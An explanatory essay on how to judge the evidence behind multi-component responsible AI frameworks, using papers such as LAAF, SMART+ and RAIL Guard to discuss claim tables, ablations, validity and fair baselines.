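# Judging the evidence for multi-component responsible AI frameworks

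## What a responsible AI framework paper is and what it claims

Responsible AI is research and practice aimed at keeping artificial intelligence systems safe, fair and answerable to the people they affect. Many papers in the field cover a single technique, such as a filter for abusive text. A framework paper's main contribution is an arrangement of several measures for others to adopt, such as checks on the training data, then a filter on the system's output, then review by a person, then a yearly audit.

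AI failures seldom have a single cause, which gives frameworks much of their appeal. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems*, start from the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that many hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A 2021 evaluation found that the program missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Better data, a proper trial before release, or staff assigned to monitor the error rate afterwards might each have helped, and a framework can include all of these measures in one document.

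Most framework papers start from principles, usually fairness, transparency, accountability and a few others. They then divide the work of building and running an AI system into stages or layers, assign duties to each, and include a diagram of how the stages connect. They end with a demonstration, either an experiment or a case study, though some stop at the diagram.

Case studies that report what happened when an organisation tried a framework are much stronger evidence than invented ones, which can only show how the framework is meant to work. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about model cards, short documents that summarise what an AI model is for and how well it performs. The original support for model cards came from two hypothetical cases. Later research found that their emphasis on accuracy figures led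 people to overlook other harms, some of which mattered more to the communities the cards were meant to serve.

### Principles, frameworks and tools

Writers on responsible AI use the words "principle", "framework" and "tool" loosely, but Kuehnert and colleagues distinguish them. A principle names a value. A framework is a conceptual structure that organises principles and strategy, and deals with what an organisation should aim for and why. A tool is a practical instrument that deals with how to achieve those aims.

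Suppose a company uses software to rank job applicants. "Treat applicants fairly whatever their sex or race" is a principle. Under a framework, the company might have to check its data, test the ranking, give rejected applicants a way to appeal and name the manager responsible for mistakes. The four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, is a tool. It flags a hiring procedure when one group's success rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. If 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women get through, the ratio is 0.6, so the rule flags the procedure.

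The difference matters because it affects what anyone can test. Two people who apply the four-fifths rule to the same numbers get the same answer, but two companies that adopt the same framework may build quite different things because they still have to make most of the decisions themselves. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) set aside 17 of 243 candidate tools because they were high-level frameworks, principles or guidelines that somebody would first have to turn into something usable.

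A title is a poor guide to whether a paper presents a framework or a tool. Berman and colleagues note that developers also call their tools "frameworks", "toolkits" or "software". A framework paper can also come with a tool, since some frameworks are downloadable programs, while others exist only as written descriptions.

### Four framework papers

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) proposes an accountability framework for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. It addresses who has to answer for an output that contributes to harm, and to whom. The researchers searched five databases, found 4,512 records and kept 122 studies, then added 12 regulatory and standards documents. From these sources they developed a framework with four layers. The first records which model is in use and where it came from. The second covers the application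 around the model, including its filters and its sources. The third is human review, and the fourth is governance, audit and redress. Traceability, clear roles and continuous monitoring apply to every layer.

Chaturvedi and colleagues illustrate the stack with an invented case in which a doctor asks for a summary of a patient's options for blood-thinning drugs. Layer one fixes which model and version are used. Layer two ties the answer to clinical guidelines, with a citation for each statement and a score for uncertainty. In layer three, a named clinician strikes out one unsupported sentence and records why. Layer four logs the change, and a later audit of a recurring problem leads to a new configuration. The authors call LAAF "a synthesis of the surveyed evidence rather than a validated artefact". They also say it assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, so it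 does not cover AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks themselves.

*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) presents working software that checks both the outputs of language models and the actions of agents. It scores each output from 0 to 10 on eight dimensions: fairness, safety, reliability, transparency, privacy, accountability, inclusivity and user impact. In its more thorough mode, the scorer is an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output. When an output falls below the pass mark, a model rewrites it using the judge's criticisms and the software scores the new version, a cycle that can repeat. For agents, RAIL Guard examines each tool call (a request to act through other software, such as sending money or deleting a file) before it runs, and can allow the call, warn or block. A blocked agent may get the chance to revise its plan.

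In three experiments, Verma and colleagues measured how often four commercial models fell below the pass mark, compared ways of repairing the failures, and tested the checks on tool calls in 400 scenarios. All three authors work at Responsible AI Labs, the organisation that distributes the software, so they have an interest in good results. They also report bad results, including that the repair method with the highest pass rate made answers less useful.

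Many framework papers offer less than either of these. Kandikatla and Radeljić's SMART+ framework pairs each of nine pillars, such as safety, monitoring and accountability, with each of six phases in an AI system's life. The 54 resulting entries list things to do, and more of them apply to riskier systems. The paper has diagrams but no case study or experiment.

Vakali and Dimitriadis (2025) present *FAIRTOPIA* as a position paper. They imagine three AI agents that guard fairness by working in a loop. One plans, one acts and one optimises, drawing on a store of knowledge about human and machine bias. They give the loop in pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-English. As printed, it repeats while the optimiser fails to meet the fairness goals *or* the number of trials is below a maximum, so a run that keeps failing would continue past the maximum. The "or" is probably a mistake for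 "and" that a first run would have exposed.

### The terms needed to judge them

Judging such papers requires a few terms, which are easier to learn from an example outside computing. Suppose a town wants fewer injuries on a street beside a school, so it adopts a package of speed bumps, a lower speed limit and a crossing guard.

| Term | Meaning | On the school street |
|---|---|---|
| Component | One separable part of a framework | The speed bumps |
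| Baseline | The alternative against which researchers compare the framework | The street before the work, or a similar street with only a warning sign |
| Ablation | An experiment that removes or replaces a component to see what it contributed | Withdrawing the guard for a month and counting again |
| Construct validity | The degree to which a score measures the quality in its name | Speeding fines are a weak measure of danger, since fines also fall when the police stop patrolling |
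| Usability | How easily the intended people can apply the framework | An ordinary road crew can install the package from the manual |
| Efficacy | Whether the framework produces its intended result under test conditions | Volunteer drivers slow down on a closed track |
| Effectiveness | Whether using the framework causes the intended result in a real setting | The package itself brings injuries down on the street |
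| Reproducibility | Whether others get the same result from the same code and data | A second analyst gets the same injury figure from the town's spreadsheet |
| Replicability | Whether a new study with new data reaches the same finding | Researchers elsewhere, on other streets, find a similar drop |

Usability, efficacy and effectiveness cause the most confusion, partly because a single study can bear on more than one of them. For Berman and colleagues, the question for efficacy is "can the RAI tool work?" and for effectiveness it is "when used, is the RAI tool impactful?" They describe a laboratory session in which people follow a tutorial and use a software toolkit to explore a dataset. If the computers and data resemble those at work, success in the lab is decent evidence that the same sort of people could use the toolkit in their jobs. It is far weaker evidence of effectiveness, because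 the session involves one person using one program, whereas teams build AI systems, and the lab leaves out the interactions between the toolkit's user and everyone else.

Ablation is a standard way in machine learning to test whether a component matters. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a classifier that uses ten features and has 88% precision, meaning that 88% of the items it flags are flagged correctly. If engineers retrain it without the first feature and precision drops to 55%, that feature was probably important. The same reasoning applies to a whole stage of a framework, such as human review.

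Scientists long used "reproducibility" and "replicability" in contradictory ways. The definitions in the table follow the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which also defines generalizability as how far results apply in other contexts or populations. A reproducible result can still be misleading. If the town's spreadsheet covers only the school holidays, every analyst who uses it will get the same number, which will look better than it should.

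### The kinds of claim

Framework papers make six main kinds of claim, often several in one sentence, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the framework leaves out nothing essential. Chaturvedi and colleagues compare LAAF with fourteen existing frameworks and related works on seven criteria and find that, to their knowledge, only LAAF covers all seven. They disclose that they did the scoring themselves. They also took the criteria from the gaps and tensions they found in their own review, and they proposed LAAF to address those gaps, so its full score is less surprising than it looks.

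The claim that each part is needed is different, because a framework can contain everything required and still include unnecessary parts. Chaturvedi and colleagues also make this claim when they write that any accountable application requires mechanisms at all four layers, working together. To support it, someone would have to show what goes wrong when a layer is absent.

Framework papers often claim usability through adjectives. Kandikatla and Radeljić call SMART+ "practical" and its guidance "actionable", but they leave checklists for practitioners to future research. It is fair to ask who would find any framework with 54 entries practical. The LAAF paper concedes that its framework assumes governance capacity that small organisations may lack.

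The claim that a framework works in tests is the easiest to recognise because it comes with numbers. RAIL Guard's three experiments support such claims. The claim that a framework works in practice is easier to miss because it can be phrased as advice. Verma and colleagues end with recommendations for deployment, including which of their methods to use in high-stakes domains. Anyone who follows that advice in a hospital is assuming that the methods work in hospitals, but the experiments used prompts and scenarios that the researchers had prepared. Kandikatla and Radeljić make a stronger claim with less evidence when they write that SMART+ "demonstrates risk mitigation, trust-building, and compliance readiness".

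Finally, authors claim that their framework carries over to other settings. SMART+ is meant for use "across industries", although its authors also describe it as tailored to healthcare. Chaturvedi and colleagues call LAAF's structure sector-agnostic and sketch how it would look in healthcare, finance and public administration. Verma and colleagues are more guarded. They developed their framework mainly in English and leave open whether it applies to other languages and regions.

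Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others, and many frameworks and tools have hardly any evidence. Kuehnert and colleagues found signs of validation for only 36.3% of the 226 tools they reviewed.

### Why many parts make a paper harder to judge

A paper about one method has one main claim to prove. A paper about a four-layer framework makes a claim about each layer and another about the whole, and it may also claim that the layers strengthen each other. If an organisation can adopt or skip each part, four layers allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations and the nine pillars of SMART+ allow 2⁹ = 512, even without considering how thoroughly each part is implemented. No study will test them all, so readers have to ask which combinations the authors tested and why.

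More parts also mean more choices. The National Academies warn that the many decisions researchers make about data and settings during a study can affect its results. Building RAIL Guard meant choosing the eight dimensions, the judge, the model that rewrites, the number of rewrites and the pass mark. The pass mark alone can greatly change the failure rate. A tenth of the outputs failed at the pass mark of 7.0, but at least half would have failed at 7.6, because the median score was 7.5.

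A good overall result also doesn't show which components caused it. If injuries on the school street decline, the town will be tempted to credit the whole package, though the speed bumps may have caused nearly all of the decline and the guard none of it. The same can happen when a pipeline includes one strong component, such as a capable model that rewrites bad answers. An organisation would then pay for useless parts if it adopted the full set, and might drop the only effective part if it chose a cheaper selection.

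Problems can also arise between the parts of a system or after the last one. Kuehnert and colleagues cite research on child abuse hotlines in which different workers made different decisions from the same algorithmic output. Every technical stage of such a system could pass its fairness test, and the workers' decisions about families could still be unfair.

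## Listing the claims and finding the evidence offered for each

Framework papers tend to be long, and by the time the evidence arrives a reader has often grown used to the claims. It is better to begin with the abstract and the conclusion, where authors put what they most want others to remember, and to turn those two passages into a table:

1. Copy out each claim in the authors' own words, one to a row, with its hedges. "May reduce errors" and "reduces errors" are different claims.
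2. Write down which of the six main kinds of claim it is.
3. Search the body of the paper for evidence and write it beside the claim: who did what, with which system, compared with what.
4. Mark the rows where this cell is empty, or where the evidence belongs to a different kind of claim.

Most of the effort goes into splitting sentences into separate claims. Kandikatla and Radeljić claim that SMART+ delivers risk mitigation, trust and readiness for compliance, which needs three rows. A count of incidents could support the part about risk, a survey of patients the part about trust, and an auditor's report the part about compliance, but their paper contains none of these.

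Some claims will fit none of the six kinds. Authors often claim to be the first to do something, and they rely on outside facts, such as what a law requires and when the requirement took effect. These claims belong in the table too, because a sensible framework can come with a mistaken reason for adopting it.

An empty cell means the authors have given no evidence for the claim, though it may still be true. Anyone who adopts the framework because of that claim is trusting the authors' judgement.

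### The study that each kind of claim needs

| Kind of claim | Evidence that could support it | What authors often offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing essential is missing | A check against requirements that other people drew up, or against records of real failures, by scorers who did not build the framework | A table of ticks that the authors filled in themselves |
| Every part is needed | An ablation | A diagram with a box for every part |
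| The intended people can use it | A usability study in which such people do their usual kind of work | Adjectives such as "practical" |
| It works in tests | An experiment with a baseline and a score that measures the intended result | An invented example |
| It works in practice | A trial in working organisations, with a comparison group | Test results, or users' opinions |
| It carries over to other settings | New studies in those settings | A paragraph on how it would look in each sector |

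Berman and colleagues give the example of a standard form for documenting datasets. Its makers may want it to make data use more transparent, reduce misuse and hold dataset builders to account. If engineers in a workshop fill in the form without trouble, that supports the claim that the form is usable. To support the claim that it reduces misuse, a study would have to show that misuse fell at a company because the company adopted the form. Many aims like this have no agreed measure yet.

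Researchers who study how people use computers have argued for years about the value of usability experiments. Berman and colleagues cite Olsen's description of a "usability trap", in which researchers run usability experiments, even flawed ones, because they think they need them to get published. They also cite Greenberg and Buxton, who pointed out that a tool can be usable and still useless.

Researchers can survey staff about how they use a framework and inspect whether they follow it, but to learn whether following it changed anything, they also need to know what would have happened otherwise. The What Works Clearinghouse, an American government service, reviews evaluations of teaching programmes and tells schools which findings are well supported. Berman and colleagues looked for a central collection of evaluations in responsible AI and found none.

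### How often the evidence exists

Anyone who fills in such tables for a while should expect many empty cells. Kuehnert and colleagues found evidence of validation for 82 of 226 tools, or 36.3%, and they were generous about what counted. A real-world pilot qualified, but so did a test of the tool's code or a hypothetical case study. The share with evidence of an effect in a real organisation must be lower, probably much lower. (They also print a count of 151 unvalidated tools, which would bring the total to 233. Their percentage for that group, 63.7%, fits 144.)

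Tools that cover the whole life of an AI system, as many frameworks aim to do, were especially rare among the 82. Only three addressed both whether a system is worth building and its monitoring after release. Two of those, an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office and a fairness checklist from Microsoft, also covered every stage in between.

Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that some of the evidence is missing because experts who consulted widely while building a tool may see no need to test it separately. Consultation probably does improve a tool, but in a claim table it belongs under how the authors built the framework, and the cell for whether the framework works stays empty.

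The evaluations that exist are mostly small usability studies. Berman and colleagues analysed 37 publications on 27 tools, chosen for variety, so their counts may not hold for the whole field. Workshops were the most common activity, in nine publications, followed by worked examples and follow-up surveys, in seven each. In three publications the developers reported their own experience with their own tool. Only four directly discussed effectiveness. Two of these reported studies of what their authors called "initial effectiveness", one in a classroom and one in a series of pilot workshops.

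Several teams in that sample described their tests as realistic. In one test, data scientists worked alone on a public dataset drawn from the 1994 US census. Other teams recruited computer science students, or colleagues from their own large technology firm. A claim table that lists a "real-world evaluation" should therefore also state who took part and what data they used.

The problem persists in work published since Berman and colleagues gathered their tools in late 2022. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how teams build responsible AI into the daily running of machine learning systems (MLOps). It included only studies that offered something concrete to use, such as a monitoring program or an audit procedure, and excluded purely conceptual work. The review still found many designs and prototypes but fewer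 tests in realistic production or over long periods, even though studies chosen this way might be expected to be better tested than the average framework.

Impressive numbers can make this gap easy to miss. One of the 44 studies describes a system for keeping phishing detectors up to date. Nirujan and colleagues report that it detected changes in the incoming data within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second. Those figures support a claim that the monitoring is fast. They don't show whether fewer people fall for phishing emails, which belongs in a separate row of the table.

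The number of tools is also easy to misuse. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) examined a catalogue kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In July 2025 the catalogue held 938 tools, including 24 trust marks, which are labels that an AI system can earn by meeting certain criteria. Transparency was the most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness, while few tools dealt with security or environmental impact. Papademas and colleagues used the OECD's labels and did not recode the entries. The counts show where developers have put their effort, but not whether any of the tools makes an AI system fairer or more transparent.

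Researchers were leaving out parts of their arguments before most responsible AI frameworks existed. Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS – Not Even Wrong?*, reviewed 121 papers on new prediction methods from the 2017 volume of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They deliberately used a lenient test, checking only whether each paper contained the steps needed to conclude that a method works, not whether the statistics were done correctly.

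All but one of the 121 papers reported a test on real data. Only 11 (9%) compared the method with an uninformed baseline, such as always predicting the most common answer, and 66 (55%) compared it with the best existing method. Confidence intervals, which give a range for how uncertain a result is, appeared in 39 papers (32%), none of which explained how they were calculated. Four papers (3%) made a formal statistical comparison, but all four lacked an uninformed baseline, so none of the 121 papers included every step of the argument. These percentages are dated and concern prediction methods, but checking for missing steps before checking the statistics works just as well on a framework paper.

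Disagreements between reviewers in these same reviews are a reason to have two people fill in the claim table separately. The three reviewers for Király and colleagues often disagreed about whether a paper had included the best existing method, and they set aside two papers on which they could not agree. Nirujan and colleagues had two people decide which studies belonged in their review. Their agreement was 0.43 for titles and abstracts and only 0.28 for full texts, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Disagreements over a claim table are worth discussing because they often occur in rows where the paper was vague.

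### Two aids for placing a paper

Knowing what type of paper one is reading helps in deciding whether a cell should be empty. In *Requirements Engineering Paper Classification and Evaluation Criteria* (2006), Wieringa, Maiden and colleagues proposed sorting papers into classes, each with its own criteria. They worried that conference committees accepted and rejected papers for the wrong reasons because members applied different criteria. Three of the classes matter most for frameworks.

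| Class | What the authors do | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Solution proposal | Describe a new technique and argue for it, perhaps with a small example | LAAF, SMART+ |
| Validation research | Investigate a technique before its use in practice, by experiment, simulation or proof | RAIL Guard's three experiments |
| Evaluation research | Investigate a technique in use, or a problem in practice | The 2021 study of the Epic Sepsis Model |

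The remaining classes cover new ways of looking at a subject, opinions and personal experience. FAIRTOPIA is part proposal and part opinion.

Readers can reasonably expect a solution proposal to be novel, clearly described and soundly argued. Rejecting it for lacking a field trial would be unfair, and citing it as if it had reported one would be just as wrong.

Researchers use the word "validation" differently. Wieringa and colleagues use it for work done before a technique reaches practice, while Kuehnert and colleagues use it for any check, including a real-world pilot. When Chaturvedi and colleagues write that LAAF is not a validated artefact, they seem to be referring to tests in deployment. A claim table should therefore record what the researchers did without using the word.

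The other aid comes from ACM SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes standards to help reviewers judge empirical research. Its standard for engineering research applies to papers whose authors invent and evaluate a technology. The authors should describe it in adequate detail, explain why anyone needs it, and discuss its limitations and the alternatives. They should also evaluate it empirically, for instance with an experiment, a case study or a benchmark, and compare it with the best alternatives or explain convincingly why they cannot. Under the standard, it is a fault if the evaluation consists only of users' opinions.

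LAAF does well on description and discussion but has no empirical evaluation. However, most of the LAAF paper is a literature review, and SIGSOFT has a separate standard for those. The review can be good even though the framework it ends with is still a proposal.

### The claim table for LAAF

These are the main claims in the abstract and conclusion of the LAAF paper:

| Claim | Kind | Evidence offered | Gap |
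|---|---|---|---|
| The first systematic review to map this literature onto binding rules "now in force" | Novelty, with a premise about the law | A comparison with 14 earlier surveys and other works | The authors did the scoring, and the premise needs checking |
| Four gaps persist in the literature | Finding of the review | 122 studies | The search may have missed relevant work |
| There are five tensions "that no surveyed instrument resolves" | Finding of the review | The authors' own synthesis | No test of any instrument |
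| LAAF addresses the gaps | Nothing essential is missing | A table comparing it with 14 other frameworks | The authors chose the criteria and did the scoring |
| LAAF is "regulator-mappable" | Usability | A table that pairs each layer with articles of law and standards | No account of a regulator or auditor using it |
| LAAF is "sector-agnostic" | Carries over to other settings | Outlines for healthcare, finance and the public sector | Nobody has built any of them |
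| LAAF works in practice | None: the authors decline to claim it | None | None |

The row on the four gaps shows why the evidence cell needs detail. Even a review of 122 studies may not show that the literature lacks something, such as shared measures of accountability, if its search was narrow. This search required each record to contain a word for a field of use, such as "healthcare", "finance" or "education", so it could have missed general work on accountability, as Chaturvedi and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations. Some of what seems to be missing from the literature could therefore have been left out by the search.

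### What a table of ticks can show

A hurried reader is most likely to remember the paper's comparison of 15 frameworks, in which only LAAF meets all seven criteria. Chaturvedi and colleagues give a framework a tick if it has a dedicated section, table or element for a criterion, a P if it only discusses the criterion in prose, and a cross if it leaves the criterion out. capAI, a procedure for assessing whether AI systems conform to the EU's AI Act, comes closest to LAAF, with three ticks and four Ps.

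The table is useful as an index. Someone looking for help with cybersecurity can see that, on the authors' reading, only one of the 14 rivals makes it part of the design. But the table is much weaker as a ranking, because the result depends so heavily on the choice of columns. If the columns instead covered whether an outside body can certify compliance, whether the framework covers AI agents, and whether anyone has tried it in a company, LAAF would get a cross in all three. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 would get a tick for certification, and Mökander and Floridi's ethics-based auditing, which they present with an industry case study, would get one for having been tried in a company.

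Several of the scores are also open to argument:

- No rival gets a tick for mapping to regulation. Even capAI gets only a P, although its whole purpose is to assess conformity with the AI Act. Perhaps the authors wanted a mapping to several laws, but their rubric doesn't mention that.
- To count as "layered", a framework must have ordered strata, each with its own accountable actor, and the authors rule out mere groups of clauses. ISO/IEC 42001 consists largely of clauses and gets a tick anyway.
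- In the text, the authors credit three instruments with addressing particular sectors. In the table, four rivals have a P in that column and none has a tick.

LAAF's own ticks need the same scrutiny. Under the rubric, a criterion that appears only in a section on future work does not earn a tick. The authors set out four criteria for evaluating LAAF in their research agenda, such as whether human review meaningfully alters outputs, and add that no instrument yet exists to measure them. LAAF still gets a tick for evaluation criteria. One could defend the tick by pointing to the indicators the authors list for each layer, such as how often reviewers override an output. Another scorer might not accept that defence, so a table like this needs more than one scorer.

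Chaturvedi and colleagues publish their rubric, list the lack of a second rater as a limitation and describe a replication package that includes every score, so none of this suggests bad faith. A remedy would take little work. Two people from outside the project could score all 105 cells without seeing the original scores, preferably on criteria that somebody else had chosen, and report how often they agreed.

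Even perfect agreement would establish only what the documents contain. A tick for human oversight means that a framework has a section on oversight. It doesn't show whether doctors who work under that framework catch more errors. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that no entry in their table, including LAAF, reports empirical validation in deployment. A framework with three ticks could easily do more good than one with seven if hospitals follow only the first.

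### Checking a premise about the law

The first row of LAAF's claim table depends on when the high-risk obligations of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, began to apply, which a reader can look up in a few minutes. Chaturvedi and colleagues write in their abstract that these obligations "have applied since 2 August 2026". The obligations concern systems that can seriously affect people, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan.

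The original Act set August 2026 as the date for uses of that kind. But Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 had postponed the obligations to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, so as of December 2026 they do not yet apply.

LAAF's four layers do not depend on a date, so the mistake does not affect the design, but it does weaken the case for urgency. The authors repeat the date in the body of the paper and say that LAAF must map onto regulation because "obligations are now binding". They also derive its three cross-cutting properties (traceability, clear roles and continuous monitoring) from articles on high-risk systems. A bank that trusted the abstract might think it already faced fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules, and might rush to adopt a framework.

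The claim about rules "now in force" is partly right, because other parts of the Act do apply. Companies that provide general-purpose AI models, for instance, have had duties under it since August 2025. An accurate abstract would have separated the duties that already apply from those still to come.

Reviews are especially prone to this kind of error because they take a long time to write. Chaturvedi and colleagues searched databases on 31 March 2026, and the law kept changing afterwards. A reader should check any legal premise against the current official text, whatever the paper's date. Checking also turns up smaller errors. Chaturvedi and colleagues rely on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Circular 2023-03 for the reasons American lenders must give when they refuse credit, but the entry in their reference list is for Circular 2022-03.

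### What an untested framework is worth

Defenders of conceptual work can reasonably reply to much of this that authors who claim no effect don't need to provide evidence of one. Chaturvedi and colleagues state in their conclusion that "no claim of effectiveness is made here". They graded 23 of the 122 studies in their review as conceptual only, by which they mean "unvalidated rather than low-value". Even Berman and colleagues, who want far more evaluation, warn that a narrow focus on it can suppress innovation. They cite Greenberg and Buxton's view that an early sketch of an idea does not need the same tests as a working prototype.

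The LAAF paper has some ideas that are useful without a test. One is the distinction between ceremonial review, in which a person signs off an output, and substantive review, in which the person questions the evidence behind it. Another, which a hospital manager could act on immediately, is that a hospital can give orders to its own staff but cannot order its language model supplier to explain how it trained the model. The hospital has to rely on its contract, on regulation or on choosing another supplier.

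The LAAF paper also describes what would prove the framework wrong, which is rare in this kind of paper. LAAF would fail if an organisation had all four layers and all three cross-cutting properties in place but still escaped accountability in a way the framework could not diagnose. The paper gives the example of a system whose records are all in order, but where people object to the decision rule itself.

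The reply works only if the claims are modest. Chaturvedi and colleagues mostly keep theirs modest, with a few exceptions. After the invented case of the doctor and the blood-thinning drugs, they write that one input "thus produces a traceable chain from provenance to redress", although nobody had run the system. SMART+ claims that its framework mitigates risk, so the reply does not apply to it.

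It also doesn't help an organisation that adopts LAAF to prevent harm. A hospital that does so is making a claim of effectiveness that the authors declined to make, and it needs evidence from elsewhere. Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest starting with documented failures of AI systems and asking which layer would have intercepted each one. They admit that published accounts cannot establish what a layer would have caught. But if the exercise turned up several failures that no layer addresses, the hospital would learn about these important gaps before spending any money.

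## Choosing the baseline and making the comparison fair

A claim that a framework works in tests means that it does better than some baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. Many coding programs include a self-repair step. When the code fails a test, the model sees its failed attempt and the test output, and tries again. Yuvraj Verma (2026) tested this step on small language models in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, self-repair solved 12.2 percentage points more tasks than a single attempt, but the same self-repair results were 6.1 points below those from asking the original question again without mentioning the failure.

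### Four baselines

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot that answers questions about loans, and somebody proposes a framework to make it safer. Four baselines are relevant:

| Baseline | At the bank | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | The chatbot as the supplier delivers it | The framework does something |
| The simplest safeguard that might do | A paragraph of instructions, or a second attempt at each bad answer | The extra parts achieve more than a cheap measure |
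| The best existing system | A filter that the bank could buy or download today | The bank has a reason to switch |
| Current human practice | Staff who answer customers or check the chatbot's answers | The bank would do better than it does now |

A framework paper should include each of these where it exists. A system with no safeguard is the easiest baseline to beat, and beating it is little use to a bank that already has a filter. According to Yuvraj Verma, researchers nearly always compare self-repair with a model that gets no second attempt. Two years earlier, a survey of the wider field of self-correction, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), also found that many studies lacked a strong enough baseline.

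Comparing a new safeguard with existing ones takes some work because they sort content in different ways. *UniGuard* (2026) compares its small safety model with several downloadable guardrails, including Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, and with two commercial language models. It converts labels that don't match into "safe" and "unsafe" so that all the systems can be scored the same way. *TWGuard* (2026) compares its model with a rival that works only when the user supplies a safety policy, and it gives both the same policy. Otherwise, the rival could have scored worse simply because it was following different rules.

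Human review is easy to leave out of the baseline because it happens outside the software. If a bank's compliance staff already correct most of its chatbot's bad answers before customers see them, a framework has to be better or cheaper than the staff, and comparing it with the chatbot alone can't show whether it is.

### The conditions of a fair comparison

A fair comparison gives the framework and the baseline the same language model and instructions. If the framework runs on a better model, nobody can tell whether the model or the framework made the difference. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) shows how much instructions can matter. It tested ShinkaEvolve, a system in which a language model improves programs over many rounds, on a puzzle about packing circles into a square. ShinkaEvolve matched its makers' published result in all three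 runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. A rival system without the hints would have looked worse for reasons unrelated to its design.

A fair baseline uses as many model calls as the method being tested. Most elaborate methods make more calls than a single answer needs, and extra attempts help by themselves. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) gives the example of Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. Three rounds take seven calls, so the fair baseline is to generate seven separate answers and take the most common one.

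Tuning also counts toward each method's budget, and authors usually know their own method far better than its competitors and tune it more carefully. *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) argues that comparisons in papers introducing a method are usually biased in its favour. It cites a study of survival prediction in which almost any method could reach almost any rank, depending on which datasets and measures the researchers chose.

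**The same cases.** Two tests with similar names can differ in difficulty. A reader commenting on the 2025 blog post *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* questioned its score of 64.3% for a mathematics model, because the model's makers had reported 55.4%. The makers' score came from the full set of questions and the post's from a subset of 500, so the two were not comparable.

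McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, require that machine learning and traditional solvers for the equations of fluid flow be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time. Traditional solvers run faster if the user accepts a rougher answer, so timing a rough machine learning solver against a traditional one set to high precision is unfair. The equivalent for a safety framework is to compare pass rates at equal usefulness, since a chatbot that refuses every question would pass many safety checks.

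### What happened when researchers ran stronger baselines

McGreivy and Hakim found 76 articles, published up to April 2023, claiming that machine learning had beaten a traditional solver on a fluid problem. In 60 of them (79%), the baseline was weak because the methods were compared at unequal accuracy or the traditional method was inefficient. They reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the traditional solver won in seven. The most cited article had reported a speed-up of about 1,000 times, which fell to a factor of 7. Another had reported that its method was 12 times faster, but it turned out to be 35 to 500 times slower. Articles with fair baselines tended to report smaller gains, so a very large reported gain is a reason to check the baseline more carefully.

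Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, had a similar problem. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 papers on deep learning methods from leading conferences and managed to reproduce seven. They tried 35 settings for each of several simple, older methods and ran them on the same data. Six of the seven new methods often performed worse than the simple ones. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone did better than a deep learning method, with a hit rate of 54% versus 42%. A larger follow-up, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 new methods.

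A weak baseline can also affect later studies. If one team beats a poorly tuned baseline, the next team may compare its work only with the first team's method, without testing older methods that might beat both.

This happened again recently in research on training language models to reason. The standard method first trains a model to imitate worked solutions, then has it practise on problems and rewards correct answers. Several teams blended the two stages and reported better results. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of the improvement to bugs in the software used to train the two-stage baseline. The worse bug discarded all but the first part of each batch of training signals in the imitation stage. The blended methods ran on other software, so this bug harmed only the baseline.

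With the bugs fixed, the standard recipe beat the best published blend on mathematics tests by 3.8 points with one model and by 22.2 points with another. One team had also tuned its baseline poorly, using a learning rate ten times lower than other teams used, among other differences. Better settings cut that team's lead over the imitation stage from 7.6 points to 2.1. One of the blends still led on tests outside mathematics, by 62.5 to 59.9.

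A baseline score can be too low even when the baseline is the model that the researchers started from. The blog post *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* examined seven widely shared papers on reward-based training and found that most had underreported the model's score before training. One paper gave a starting score of 49%, but the score was 64.3% in Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, which retested many models under standard conditions and found that most gains from reward-based training were small. A commenter on the blog post reasonably objected that a better test procedure might raise the scores before and after training equally. The reply agreed that everyone should retest both models, but said that the trained ones were not available. The evidence therefore shows that the seven papers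 had not established that the training worked, although it may have.

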